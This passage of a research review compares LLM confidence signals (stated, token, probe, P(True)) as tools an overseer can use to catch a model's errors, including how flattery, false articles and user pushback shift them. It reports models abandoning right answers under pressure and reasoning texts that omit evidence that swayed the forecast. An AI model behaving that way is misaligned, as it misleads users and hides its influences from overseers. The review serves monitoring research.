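Reinforcement learning alone had a different effect. When a version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from the base model to GRPO on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted once to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of probes refitted at each step fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against treating the recovered half as a change of direction and the rest as lost information, because a probe can also fail for other reasons.

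Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, had much better results with old probes. For each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos trained a probe to recognize harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on held-out prompt types from the training benchmark, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set of prompts.

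The old probes worked even though the direction from safe to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a share of the separation between the classes equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 at 35°. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of it. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can stay high with a smaller separation as long as harmful prompts still score higher than safe ones. But a good AUROC doesn't show that the old probe's probabilities are still right. If every activation shifts by the same amount, the order of the scores stays the same, but a score of 0.8 may no longer correspond to an 80% chance that the prompt is harmful.

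The two studies may disagree because they used activations from different positions. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the user's text, while Ravulapalli and Chadha used the position where the model is about to answer. Laubrock compared the two kinds of position. When probes trained on the base model were applied to the post-trained model, they lost at most 0.15 in $d'$ on average at positions in the text. At the last position of the prompt, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Even new probes trained on the post-trained model did worse there than before post-training in four of the six families, on at least one kind of text, so some information had become less accessible.

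This matters for correctness probes, which often use the last token. The results suggest that a probe trained before a model update is likely to lose accuracy afterward. But the probes in these studies predicted authorship, truth, word pairs or harmful requests, and none of these studies tested a probe for the correctness of the model's own answers across the stages of post-training. An overseer should test an old correctness probe on graded answers from the new model before relying on it.

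### Which changes come from RLHF

The label "instruction-tuned" usually covers supervised fine-tuning, some form of preference training and sometimes RLVR. The 30-model comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the Llama 2 comparison by Tian and colleagues and the five model pairs studied by Huang and colleagues all compare a base model with one that has been through all of its post-training stages. These comparisons can show that post-training as a whole was associated with higher confidence, but not that RLHF caused the increase.

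The PPO runs of Leng and colleagues isolate the effect of RLHF, since each started from a fine-tuned model and changed nothing else. They cover stated confidence in two older models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The Tülu 3 sequence isolates the effect of preference training on token confidence, but that training was DPO, and each stage was run once, in a fixed order. RLVR might act differently on a model that hadn't been through DPO first. The GRPO runs on Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B provide evidence on RLVR alone. The distilled models in Tsatsos's experiments had only supervised fine-tuning, so those results don't show the effect of reinforcement learning. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed from their base models.

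Outsiders can't make these distinctions for closed frontier models. According to *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), their developers use reinforcement learning but haven't documented the reward functions. If a developer rewards calibration as well as correctness, the 0.6/0.4 argument no longer applies in its simple form, and only measurements on the released model can show how reliable its confidence scores are.

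| Signal | Typical change after post-training | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Rises for right and wrong answers alike and overstates accuracy. The rise starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with DPO and RLVR. | Good for the direction, which theory and several model families support. Weak for the size of each stage's effect, which rests mainly on one training recipe. |
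| Stated confidence | Moves toward the top of the scale and becomes less well calibrated. RLHF can also make it worse at ranking answers. | Fairly good for RLHF in small models, from controlled PPO runs. Broader comparisons agree but mix training stages and prompts. |
| Probe fitted to the new model | Usually still works. Accuracy can rise after supervised fine-tuning and fall somewhat where the model forms its answer. | Moderate for properties such as truth and authorship. No direct test for correctness. |
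| Probe kept from the old model | Works well on the tokens of the user's text and loses accuracy where the model forms its answer. | Moderate for ranking, from three studies of other properties. No direct test for correctness or for calibration. |

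## Testing which signal predicts errors

An overseer has to test confidence signals on graded answers to find out which one will identify a model's errors, because the model's training history alone isn't enough to tell. Sarfati and colleagues ran such tests on forecasts and math problems. None of their models had been trained against a probe, so nothing had pushed the activations toward patterns that would mislead one.

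### Forecasts of news events

Sarfati and colleagues' main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developer trained with RLVR to forecast news events. The prompt gives a question, some background and usually a few news summaries. The model reasons, answers in a few words and states the probability that it is right. The researchers drew ten forecasts for each of 302 questions. Stated and probe confidence ranked the forecasts equally well (AUROC about 0.76), but the probe's ECE was less than half that of stated confidence.

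Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and far too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time, so an overseer who accepted them would expect 25% to be wrong when 56% were. Changing the sampling temperature wouldn't have helped, since accuracy stayed near 37% and mean stated confidence near 50% at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.6. But agreement among samples fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a threshold on agreement is only valid at the temperature used to set it.

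The tie in ranking may partly come from training. The prompts describe a reward for the model based on the Brier score, which favors honest probabilities. If the developer trained the model with that reward, the training targeted stated confidence directly. Results from two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are consistent with this explanation, because their stated confidence ranked forecasts less well.

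| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Probe's AUROC advantage without leaks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

The last column leaves out the leaked answers and probabilities described earlier, and only GLM-4.5-Air still shows a clear gain. For GLM-4.7-Flash, so few responses remain that the data are consistent with either an advantage of 0.1 or no advantage.

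The gaps in ECE are large, but a fair comparison would need recalibrated stated confidence, which these forecasting tests didn't include.

Questions from other news sources were a harder test for the 8B forecaster. The probe's ECE was 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587. The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence, but its ECE was more than three times as high as on the original questions, so a threshold set on those questions would let through more errors than planned.

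### Unfamiliar math problems

For math, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 problems from a standard training set and tested them on 145 competition problems, with four attempts at each. The probe read the activations just before the final answer. On ordinary Qwen3-8B, it had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for token confidence. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.090 to 0.197. The probe's ECE was 0.083, while token confidence had an ECE of 0.270 even after recalibration. The model didn't state its confidence in this test, so the result doesn't show how well stated confidence predicts errors.

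The second model was Qwen3-8B trained with Ma and colleagues' method to state calibrated confidence. The probe ranked its answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 and a lead over token confidence of 0.023 to 0.109 (95% interval), but recalibrated stated confidence had the lower ECE. The probe would therefore be better for an overseer choosing which solutions to check by hand, and the recalibrated number for one who needs a usable probability. The size of the ECE advantage is unclear, because the paper reports a difference of 0.040 but gives two values that are 0.018 apart.

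The rise from 0.894 to 0.929 is not good evidence that calibration training improved the internal information, because the two models wrote different solutions and the probe's training problems overlap with the data used to train the second model.

Probes trained on random labels or shuffled activations scored near chance, which rules out some errors in the procedure but not every shortcut. Sarfati and colleagues capped each solution at 3,000 tokens. A solution that hits the cap counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, so a probe may only be detecting unfinished work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* illustrates how much a cap can matter. 60.6% of a model's answers to school math problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, compared with 94.2% of its readable answers with a limit of 448.

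### Forecasts the model has settled in advance

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much reasoning contributes to a forecast and its stated confidence. They gave a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer at once. On 67% of the 302 questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. On two other sets of news questions, the shares were 64% and 56%.

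Stated confidence hardly changed either, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the numbers given with and without reasoning on the main questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and produced the same wrong answer in 72%.

A forced answer also provides a signal that takes little compute. Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the eight most likely answers to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is low when one answer has most of the probability. They then split the questions into thirds.

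| Entropy of the candidate answers | Accuracy of the forced answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

A classifier built on this distribution let the model skip its reasoning when reasoning was unlikely to help. This saved 30–47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the classifier did better than a rule based on stated confidence. It can save computation but can't be relied on to find safe answers, since 44% of the answers in the best third were still wrong.

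If, as these results suggest, the prompt mostly determines both the answer and the stated confidence, then a confidence signal can do well just by tracking which questions the model tends to miss. This would explain why, in the earlier forecasting comparison, a probe on the prompt alone ranked the 8B forecaster's answers about as well as a probe on the full reasoning.

### Question difficulty and the model's own errors

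A confidence signal can get good ECE and AUROC scores by tracking only question difficulty, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right on easy questions and 30 of 100 right on hard ones. A probe outputs 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one, regardless of the answer. Its ECE is 0. Of the 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks 6,300 correctly, ties on 3,000 and ranks 300 backward, for an AUROC of 0.81.

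In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia, using activations from after the model read the question but before it began to answer. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on unfamiliar knowledge questions, and were better at it than stated confidence. An overseer could use such a probe to send hard questions to a person before the model starts answering.

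Often, a classifier can predict errors without even using the model's activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared question-only probes with four classifiers that did not use activations. The simplest used the words of the question. The second used features such as the question's length and the year it mentions, the third added its subject, and the fourth also added a label for how well known the fact was. The year is an easy clue because a model usually fails on questions about events after its training data end, and a mention of 2025 identifies such a question.

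On Kazei's 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these text classifiers. On obscure facts, it was 2.5 points less accurate. On PopQA, a standard set of questions about people, places and works, its advantage was 4.4 points, compared with 24.9 for a probe on Llama 3.2 3B. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a text classifier's accuracy on the same questions for comparison.

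*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic problems, comparing answers to the same question to control for difficulty. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only responses that hadn't stated an answer by that point. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But on 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe.

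When the probe scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it gave the right one the higher score in 74% of pairs, so its score reflected more than the question's difficulty. With only 73 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The same test was inconclusive on school math problems and on a second version of the model.

A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe on these pairs. An overseer could therefore have found the early signs of an error in the text, without access to the activations. When several complete answers to a question were available, using the probe along with their agreement did not measurably improve decisions about whether to abstain.

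*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) offers a template for such a text-only control. It trains a language model to predict whether another, named model will answer a prompt correctly, and tests versions with and without the answer. The main controls answer different questions:

| Control | Result that should worry the overseer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the question's text | As good as the probe | The probe may only recognize topics or hard questions. |
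| Probe on the question alone | As good as the probe on the answer | Reading the answer's activations adds nothing. |
| Text classifier on the question and response | As good as the probe | The overseer doesn't need the activations. |
| Pairs of answers to the same question | Probe near 0.5 | The probe doesn't detect the model's own errors. |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | Clearly above 0.5 | The test has a leak or a bug. |

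### Probes before and after the solution

A probe that reads the finished answer has more information, but the model has to produce the answer first. Kale asked models for their confidence before and after they attempted each problem. The later ratings usually predicted errors better. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average AUROC on math problems rose from 0.61 to 0.77. But in some cases it fell, such as from 0.77 to 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems.

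Kale also trained probes at both stages on five open models. After the solution, the best probe had an AUROC 0.10 higher than stated confidence on factual questions, 0.07 higher on math and 0.15 higher on logic. The probes also had lower ECE, but Kale didn't recalibrate the stated numbers.

Future confidence distillation tries to get the later probe's accuracy at the earlier probe's price. First, a probe learns to predict correctness from activations recorded after the solution. Its output for problem $i$ is $t_i$, say 0.8. A second predictor then sees only activations from before the solution and learns to output a number $\hat{c}_i$ close to $t_i$, by minimizing

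$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2.$$

The first probe is needed only for training. After that, the second predictor gives its score before the model writes anything, while measuring confidence after the answer takes more than twice as much computation. A plausible reason the method works is that the second predictor can learn more from scores of 0.55 and 0.95 than from two "correct" labels.

| AUROC | Ordinary probe before the solution | Distilled predictor before the solution | Probe after the solution |
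|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Math | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor closes between half and three quarters of the gap. Kale also reports that it beats an ordinary early probe with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison favors the predictor, because the probe that supplied its targets had trained on the full training set of about a thousand labelled answers. An overseer with only 25 graded answers couldn't reproduce that result. Since the predictor uses only the question, it also has the same limitation as any other question-only probe.

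### Transfer to other tasks and models

An overseer rarely has graded answers for every kind of question a model will meet, so a probe has to work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can transfer from one task to another but fail in the reverse direction. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers on two tasks, trivia and MNLI, asked whether each answer was correct, and trained a probe to predict the model's verdict. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

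| Probe trained on | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe learned a general signal of the model's uncertainty about its answer, while the trivia probe learned something specific to trivia. The trivia probe's excellent score on its own task did not reveal this.

These probes predicted whether the model would approve its own answer, which is a poor guide to correctness. On trivia, Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so even perfect predictions of approval would miss about two thirds of the errors. Probes for a harder target, whether a changed answer would be right, transferred poorly in both directions.

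*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for failed transfer. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a correctness direction. On single question-and-answer pairs, this direction had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for token confidence. A direction from science exam questions also worked on related academic subjects but failed on TruthfulQA's misconception questions. In two of the three small models tested, the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.15.

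That can't be the whole explanation, because the trivia and MNLI probes in Gemma had a cosine of only 0.13, yet one of them transferred well. A small cosine between two probes is a reason to test transfer, but a probe may still transfer well.

How well a probe transfers to new question sets also depends on the model. Kazei trained correctness probes on each of three question sets and applied them unchanged to the other two. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat a constant guess by 18.9 percentage points on questions from their own set and by 15.2 on the other sets, so they kept 81% of their advantage. The probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse than a constant guess on the other sets, on average.

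Kazei suspects that Llama's post-training caused the difference by teaching the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Size is a less likely cause, since moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B hardly increased the probe's advantage over the text classifiers. But the three models differ in many other ways, and only varying the post-training within one model family could confirm the cause.

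Kale's distilled predictors had similar results on larger models. With 500 training examples, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.186 on questions from the same dataset and 0.273 on another dataset from the same domain. When transferred to a different domain, for example from factual questions to math, they had no consistent advantage over ordinary early probes.

### Degraded images

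A shift can also come from the quality of the input. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two models with about 2 billion parameters 100 food photos, each with four possible labels. The models saw clean versions of the photos and versions with six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels. Ferdous compared stated confidence with token confidence and didn't test probes.

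Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under strong glare, which caused 13 errors, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 and stated confidence had 0.69, although the 95% intervals overlap slightly. The gap was wider on clean photos, at 0.92 against 0.49, but that comparison is less reliable because the model got only one of the 100 photos wrong. The 0.92 means only that this wrong answer had lower token confidence than about 92% of the right ones, and one more error could have changed the figure a lot.

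In severe low light, accuracy fell to 22%, close to guessing, while stated confidence dropped by 0.03 and token confidence by 0.06. This condition gives the most informative comparison because it produced 78 errors. Token confidence did not predict them better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.68 for stated confidence. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a usable number, and its token confidence also fell to about chance at predicting errors in severe low light.

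Recalibrating the model on clean photos worsened its calibration in severe low light, raising the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The model was nearly always right on clean photos, so temperature scaling pushed its confidence up from 0.87 to 0.98. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before a photo reaches the model, since neither signal reacts when a photo is too dark to read.

### Larger models, long answers and agents

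Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed models with up to 70 billion. GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion but uses only about 12 billion for any one token. Boppana and colleagues probed the much bigger DeepSeek-R1, but only to predict which option it would choose.

The graded answers were also short, each a name, a number or a letter, even where the model reasoned at length. A two-page report with 39 correct claims and one false one can't be labeled simply right or wrong. An overseer would have to split it into claims, grade each one and find out where in the text a probe should read. The results on short answers don't show whether that works.

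Agents add another difficulty because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. Kale leaves tool use, long-horizon planning and agentic work to future research on confidence distillation. A probe that does well on exam questions is therefore untested as a monitor for an agent that edits files or books flights. Testing it on agents would require labels for whole tasks as well as for steps, and all the steps of a task would have to be in the same data split.

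### The test an overseer should run

The fair-comparison procedure described earlier uses the same prompts, labels and recalibration for all signals, but it doesn't specify how many answers to grade or which questions to include.

The number of errors matters more than the number of answers. For a score with AUROC $A$, tested on $n_r$ right and $n_w$ wrong answers to different questions, a standard approximation of the standard error is

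$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_r-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_w-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_r\, n_w}}.$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. For an AUROC of 0.75, this gives:

| Graded answers | Errors among them | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.75 ± 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 ± 0.04 |
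| 2,000 | 200 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |

Grading 1,000 answers instead of 100 barely helps if the number of errors stays at 10. The signals in this section often differed by 0.05 to 0.10, so 100 errors is a reasonable minimum and 200 is better. For a clinic whose model answers 90% of drug questions correctly, that means grading 1,000 to 2,000 answers for the test alone. Several answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

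Training the probe can take fewer labels than the test. Kale's distilled predictors improved little beyond 300 to 400 examples, and Armstrong and colleagues saw no gain beyond 50. If labels are scarce, most should go to the test. The same labels can be used for every signal that needs fitting. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one set of splits for its probes and for recalibrated versions of stated confidence and P(True).

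The clinic should also set aside a shifted test set of questions that differ from the training data in ways it expects to encounter. For example, it could keep questions about cancer drugs out of all training and recalibration and use them only in this set. Questions about recently approved drugs could form a second set, and a system that reads photos needs a set of dark and blurred ones. Each set needs its own 100 errors. The clinic has to finalize the probe, the recalibration rules and the acceptance threshold before anyone looks at the results.

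On each test set, the clinic compares the signals with the question-only and text-only controls. For some questions, it should also sample several answers to get pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With at least 100 such pairs, each from a different question, the margin of error is at most 10 percentage points.

Finally, the clinic should count the errors among the answers that its threshold would accept. Even if 300 accepted answers to different questions contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. If the count is acceptable for ordinary questions but too high for questions about cancer drugs, the clinic can use the signal for the ordinary questions but has to keep checking the cancer drug answers by hand.

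## How prompts and misleading evidence move each signal

A threshold that worked in testing can fail in use because the prompts are different, even if the model's weights haven't changed. For example, a doctor may flatter or scold the model, wrongly insist that sotorasib acts on KRAS G12D, or paste in an article that makes the same mistake.

Suppose the model had first given the right answer, G12C. The doctor's message could then cause either of two failures. The model may be persuaded: it answers G12D and a probe now also scores G12D higher, so the signals move together and raise no alarm. Or only its wording may change: it writes G12D, or states less confidence in G12C, while the probe still favors G12C, so the signals part. ("Persuaded" describes these measurements and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs.)

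### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment alongside their 30-model comparison, in which they put short remarks before the prompt. Some remarks criticized the model's last answer, some called the model a genius, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The experiment used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight classification tasks.

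| Added text | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Request to reflect the model's internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token confidence. Irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence slightly more than criticism did, so the effect may come largely from adding any text at all. Asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities did not significantly change either number.

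This looks like only a change in wording, but that is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the remarks also moved token confidence or made stated confidence worse at predicting errors. The three models also appear to be base versions, and chat models may react differently.

Asking base models for a confidence score lowered their mean token confidence from 0.62 to 0.60 or 0.57, depending on the prompt, without changing accuracy. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that stated confidence also changes with the phrasing of the request, though less in larger models.

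### Removing a source and adding a false one

Documents can affect a model much more than tone can. The 8B news forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right 86–94% of the time when the supplied news mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when it didn't. They tested how changing the documents affected its confidence and written reasoning.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 pairs of original and shortened prompts. They compared the forecasts in each pair, averaged over three runs. They also measured how much the reasoning texts overlapped in words and character sequences, allowing for variation between runs of the same prompt.

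Removing the article moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance, so someone reading it would have had no sign that the article mattered.

The second experiment added one false article to the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. On 14.7% it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence, and on 2.5% it adopted the evidence without mentioning the article. The 2.5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because it is a share of all questions and the 23% is a share of influential articles.

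A correctness probe followed the forecasts better than the reasoning did. Across both experiments, the sizes of the probe's and forecast's shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. For the reasoning text, the correlation was 0.215, but it covers only the removal experiment. In the 107 silent cases, the probe still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

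Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is an overstatement. The "forecast" in these comparisons is the probability the model states at the end of its response, so the result shows the probe and stated confidence moving together while the explanation lags behind. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything or that the probe can recognize false evidence. If a false article raises both numbers, they will agree, and an overseer who compares them won't see a problem.

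The measure can also miss a change of answer, because it records no change when a model switches from one answer at 60% confidence to another at 60%.

### Disagreement and repeated questions

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured all three signals and P(True) in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received a second message from the user.

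| Second message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

A bare objection made the model abandon most of its right answers but correct few of its wrong ones. When the objection named an answer, the model tended to switch to that answer. Images don't seem to change this much. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed multimodal models 57.9% of the time, more often than an appeal to authority (45.1%) or to consensus (39.8%). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a milder challenge, "Are you sure?", changed 4–11% of answers, while explicit false pressure changed 15–34%.

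Tran then scored the signals before and after a message that challenged the answer and proposed a wrong one. The probe was trained only on first answers and tested on questions that weren't in its training data.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
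| Probe confidence | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Token and probe confidence lost much of their ability to rank the answers, while P(True) kept it. This message changed 30 answers from right to wrong, and P(True) fell by an average of 0.845 on them. The model wrote a wrong answer and then, when asked whether it was true, gave it a low probability. The message changed little beyond what the model wrote, which P(True) revealed and token confidence did not.

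The lower ECE of stated confidence isn't a useful improvement, because mean stated confidence remained about 0.3 below accuracy. It was 0.28 when accuracy was 0.59, and 0.10 when accuracy was 0.44.

Simply asking again also moved the signals, although almost no answers changed. Stated confidence fell by 0.10, while token confidence rose by 0.14 and probe confidence by 0.15. On held-out questions, probe confidence rose by 0.32 for wrong answers that the model repeated. An overseer who used the second probe reading would have become more confident in those errors. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise, but four other models showed no consistent rise, so this may not be a general property of probes.

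Token confidence in an earlier answer probably rises when that answer is in the text, because its presence makes the same words more likely. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer or replacing it with "xx". Token confidence in the answer was 0.21 higher when it was shown.

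Stated confidence and P(True) do worse in a broader comparison. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, sent persuasive messages to three models on three question sets. ECE rose in all nine combinations for token confidence, and in eight of the nine for both stated confidence and P(True). In 23.7% of the conversations where Llama-3.1-8B's token confidence increased, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

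For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia, the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.436 to 0.582 and that of P(True) from 0.314 to 0.383, which directly contradicts Tran's result. The studies used different messages and may have asked for confidence differently. A loss of accuracy can also bring stated confidence closer to accuracy if confidence starts below it, as in Tran's experiment, but widens the gap if confidence starts above it. The broader comparison focused on calibration, so P(True) may still have ranked the answers well there, but one model's results aren't enough to justify relying on P(True) under pressure.

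Training a probe on persuasive conversations improves its calibration. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small network on activations from both turns, and its ECE after persuasion stayed below 0.10 in all nine combinations. But on trivia with Llama, its Brier score over the whole conversation was 0.200, only slightly better than the 0.222 for token confidence. The probe may have learned mostly how much accuracy drops after persuasion, and less about which answers are wrong.

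### How far confidence should move

Some movement is appropriate, since a good objection should lower confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues worked out how much. They gave Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, then told it which option another model had chosen and how accurate that model was. Suppose Gemma's confidence in its own option is $p$, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the new confidence should be

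$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, opposing advice should lower Gemma's confidence to 0.63, and Gemma should keep its answer. When its earlier answer was hidden, its token confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as it should under the rule. In this example, its confidence would fall to 0.37, and Gemma would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by about the right amount, 1.1 times as far as it should.

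An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so $p'$ equals $p$. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's initial confidence was 0.77, Gemma changed its answer about half the time.

### Evidence that models are persuaded

Agreement with a mistaken user is often called sycophancy, which suggests that the model says what the user wants to hear. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this by telling two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models either that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases.

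The models also followed false claims from other sources, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. This is consistent with models treating a claim in the prompt as evidence and giving it too much weight. The test isn't conclusive, because a habit of agreeing could persist when the user isn't looking, and the researchers recorded answers rather than confidence.

A model that resists false claims, such as a mistaken doctor's, may also ignore correct ones from a reliable source, such as a reference book. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct.

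Sometimes a model that changes its answer had no firm answer to begin with. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that models almost always stuck to well-established facts but accepted the user's claim more often on puzzles when that claim was harder to check.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also looked inside smaller models, using the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Without a user's opinion in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B developed a clear preference for the right option in its later layers. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it never developed that preference, and by about layer 19 of 32 it favored the user's option. So the model wasn't settling on the right answer and then replacing it at the last step. However, the logit lens only shows information in a form that the output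 step can use, so a trained probe might still find the right answer.

A probe can follow a conversation even when it was built to resist misleading prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. The training data included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the probe would learn more than which reply the prompt called for. They then measured

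$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's raw score, $q_i$ a question, and $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ its true and false answers. If the true answer to one question scores 2 and the false one −1, that question adds 3. If a conversation reverses the scores, it adds −3.

The researchers replayed a conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. For questions on those topics, the margin became negative, meaning the probe scored false answers above true ones. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. An overseer who checked the probe with only general questions during such a conversation would miss the reversal. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it as a story.

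### Telling persuasion from a change of wording

Token confidence measures how likely the model is to write an answer, so when a user gets the model to write G12D, the token confidence of G12D normally rises too. An overseer can use it to detect that only the stated confidence changed, but needs P(True) or a probe that reads the answer to detect that the model wrote an answer it would otherwise rate as wrong.

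| | Persuaded | Only the stated number changed | Only the written answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Favors the user's claim | Little change | Favors the user's claim |
| Probe or P(True) | Favors the user's claim | Little change | Still favors the original answer |
| Comparison that reveals it | Before and after the message | Stated against internal confidence | Written answer against the probe or P(True) |

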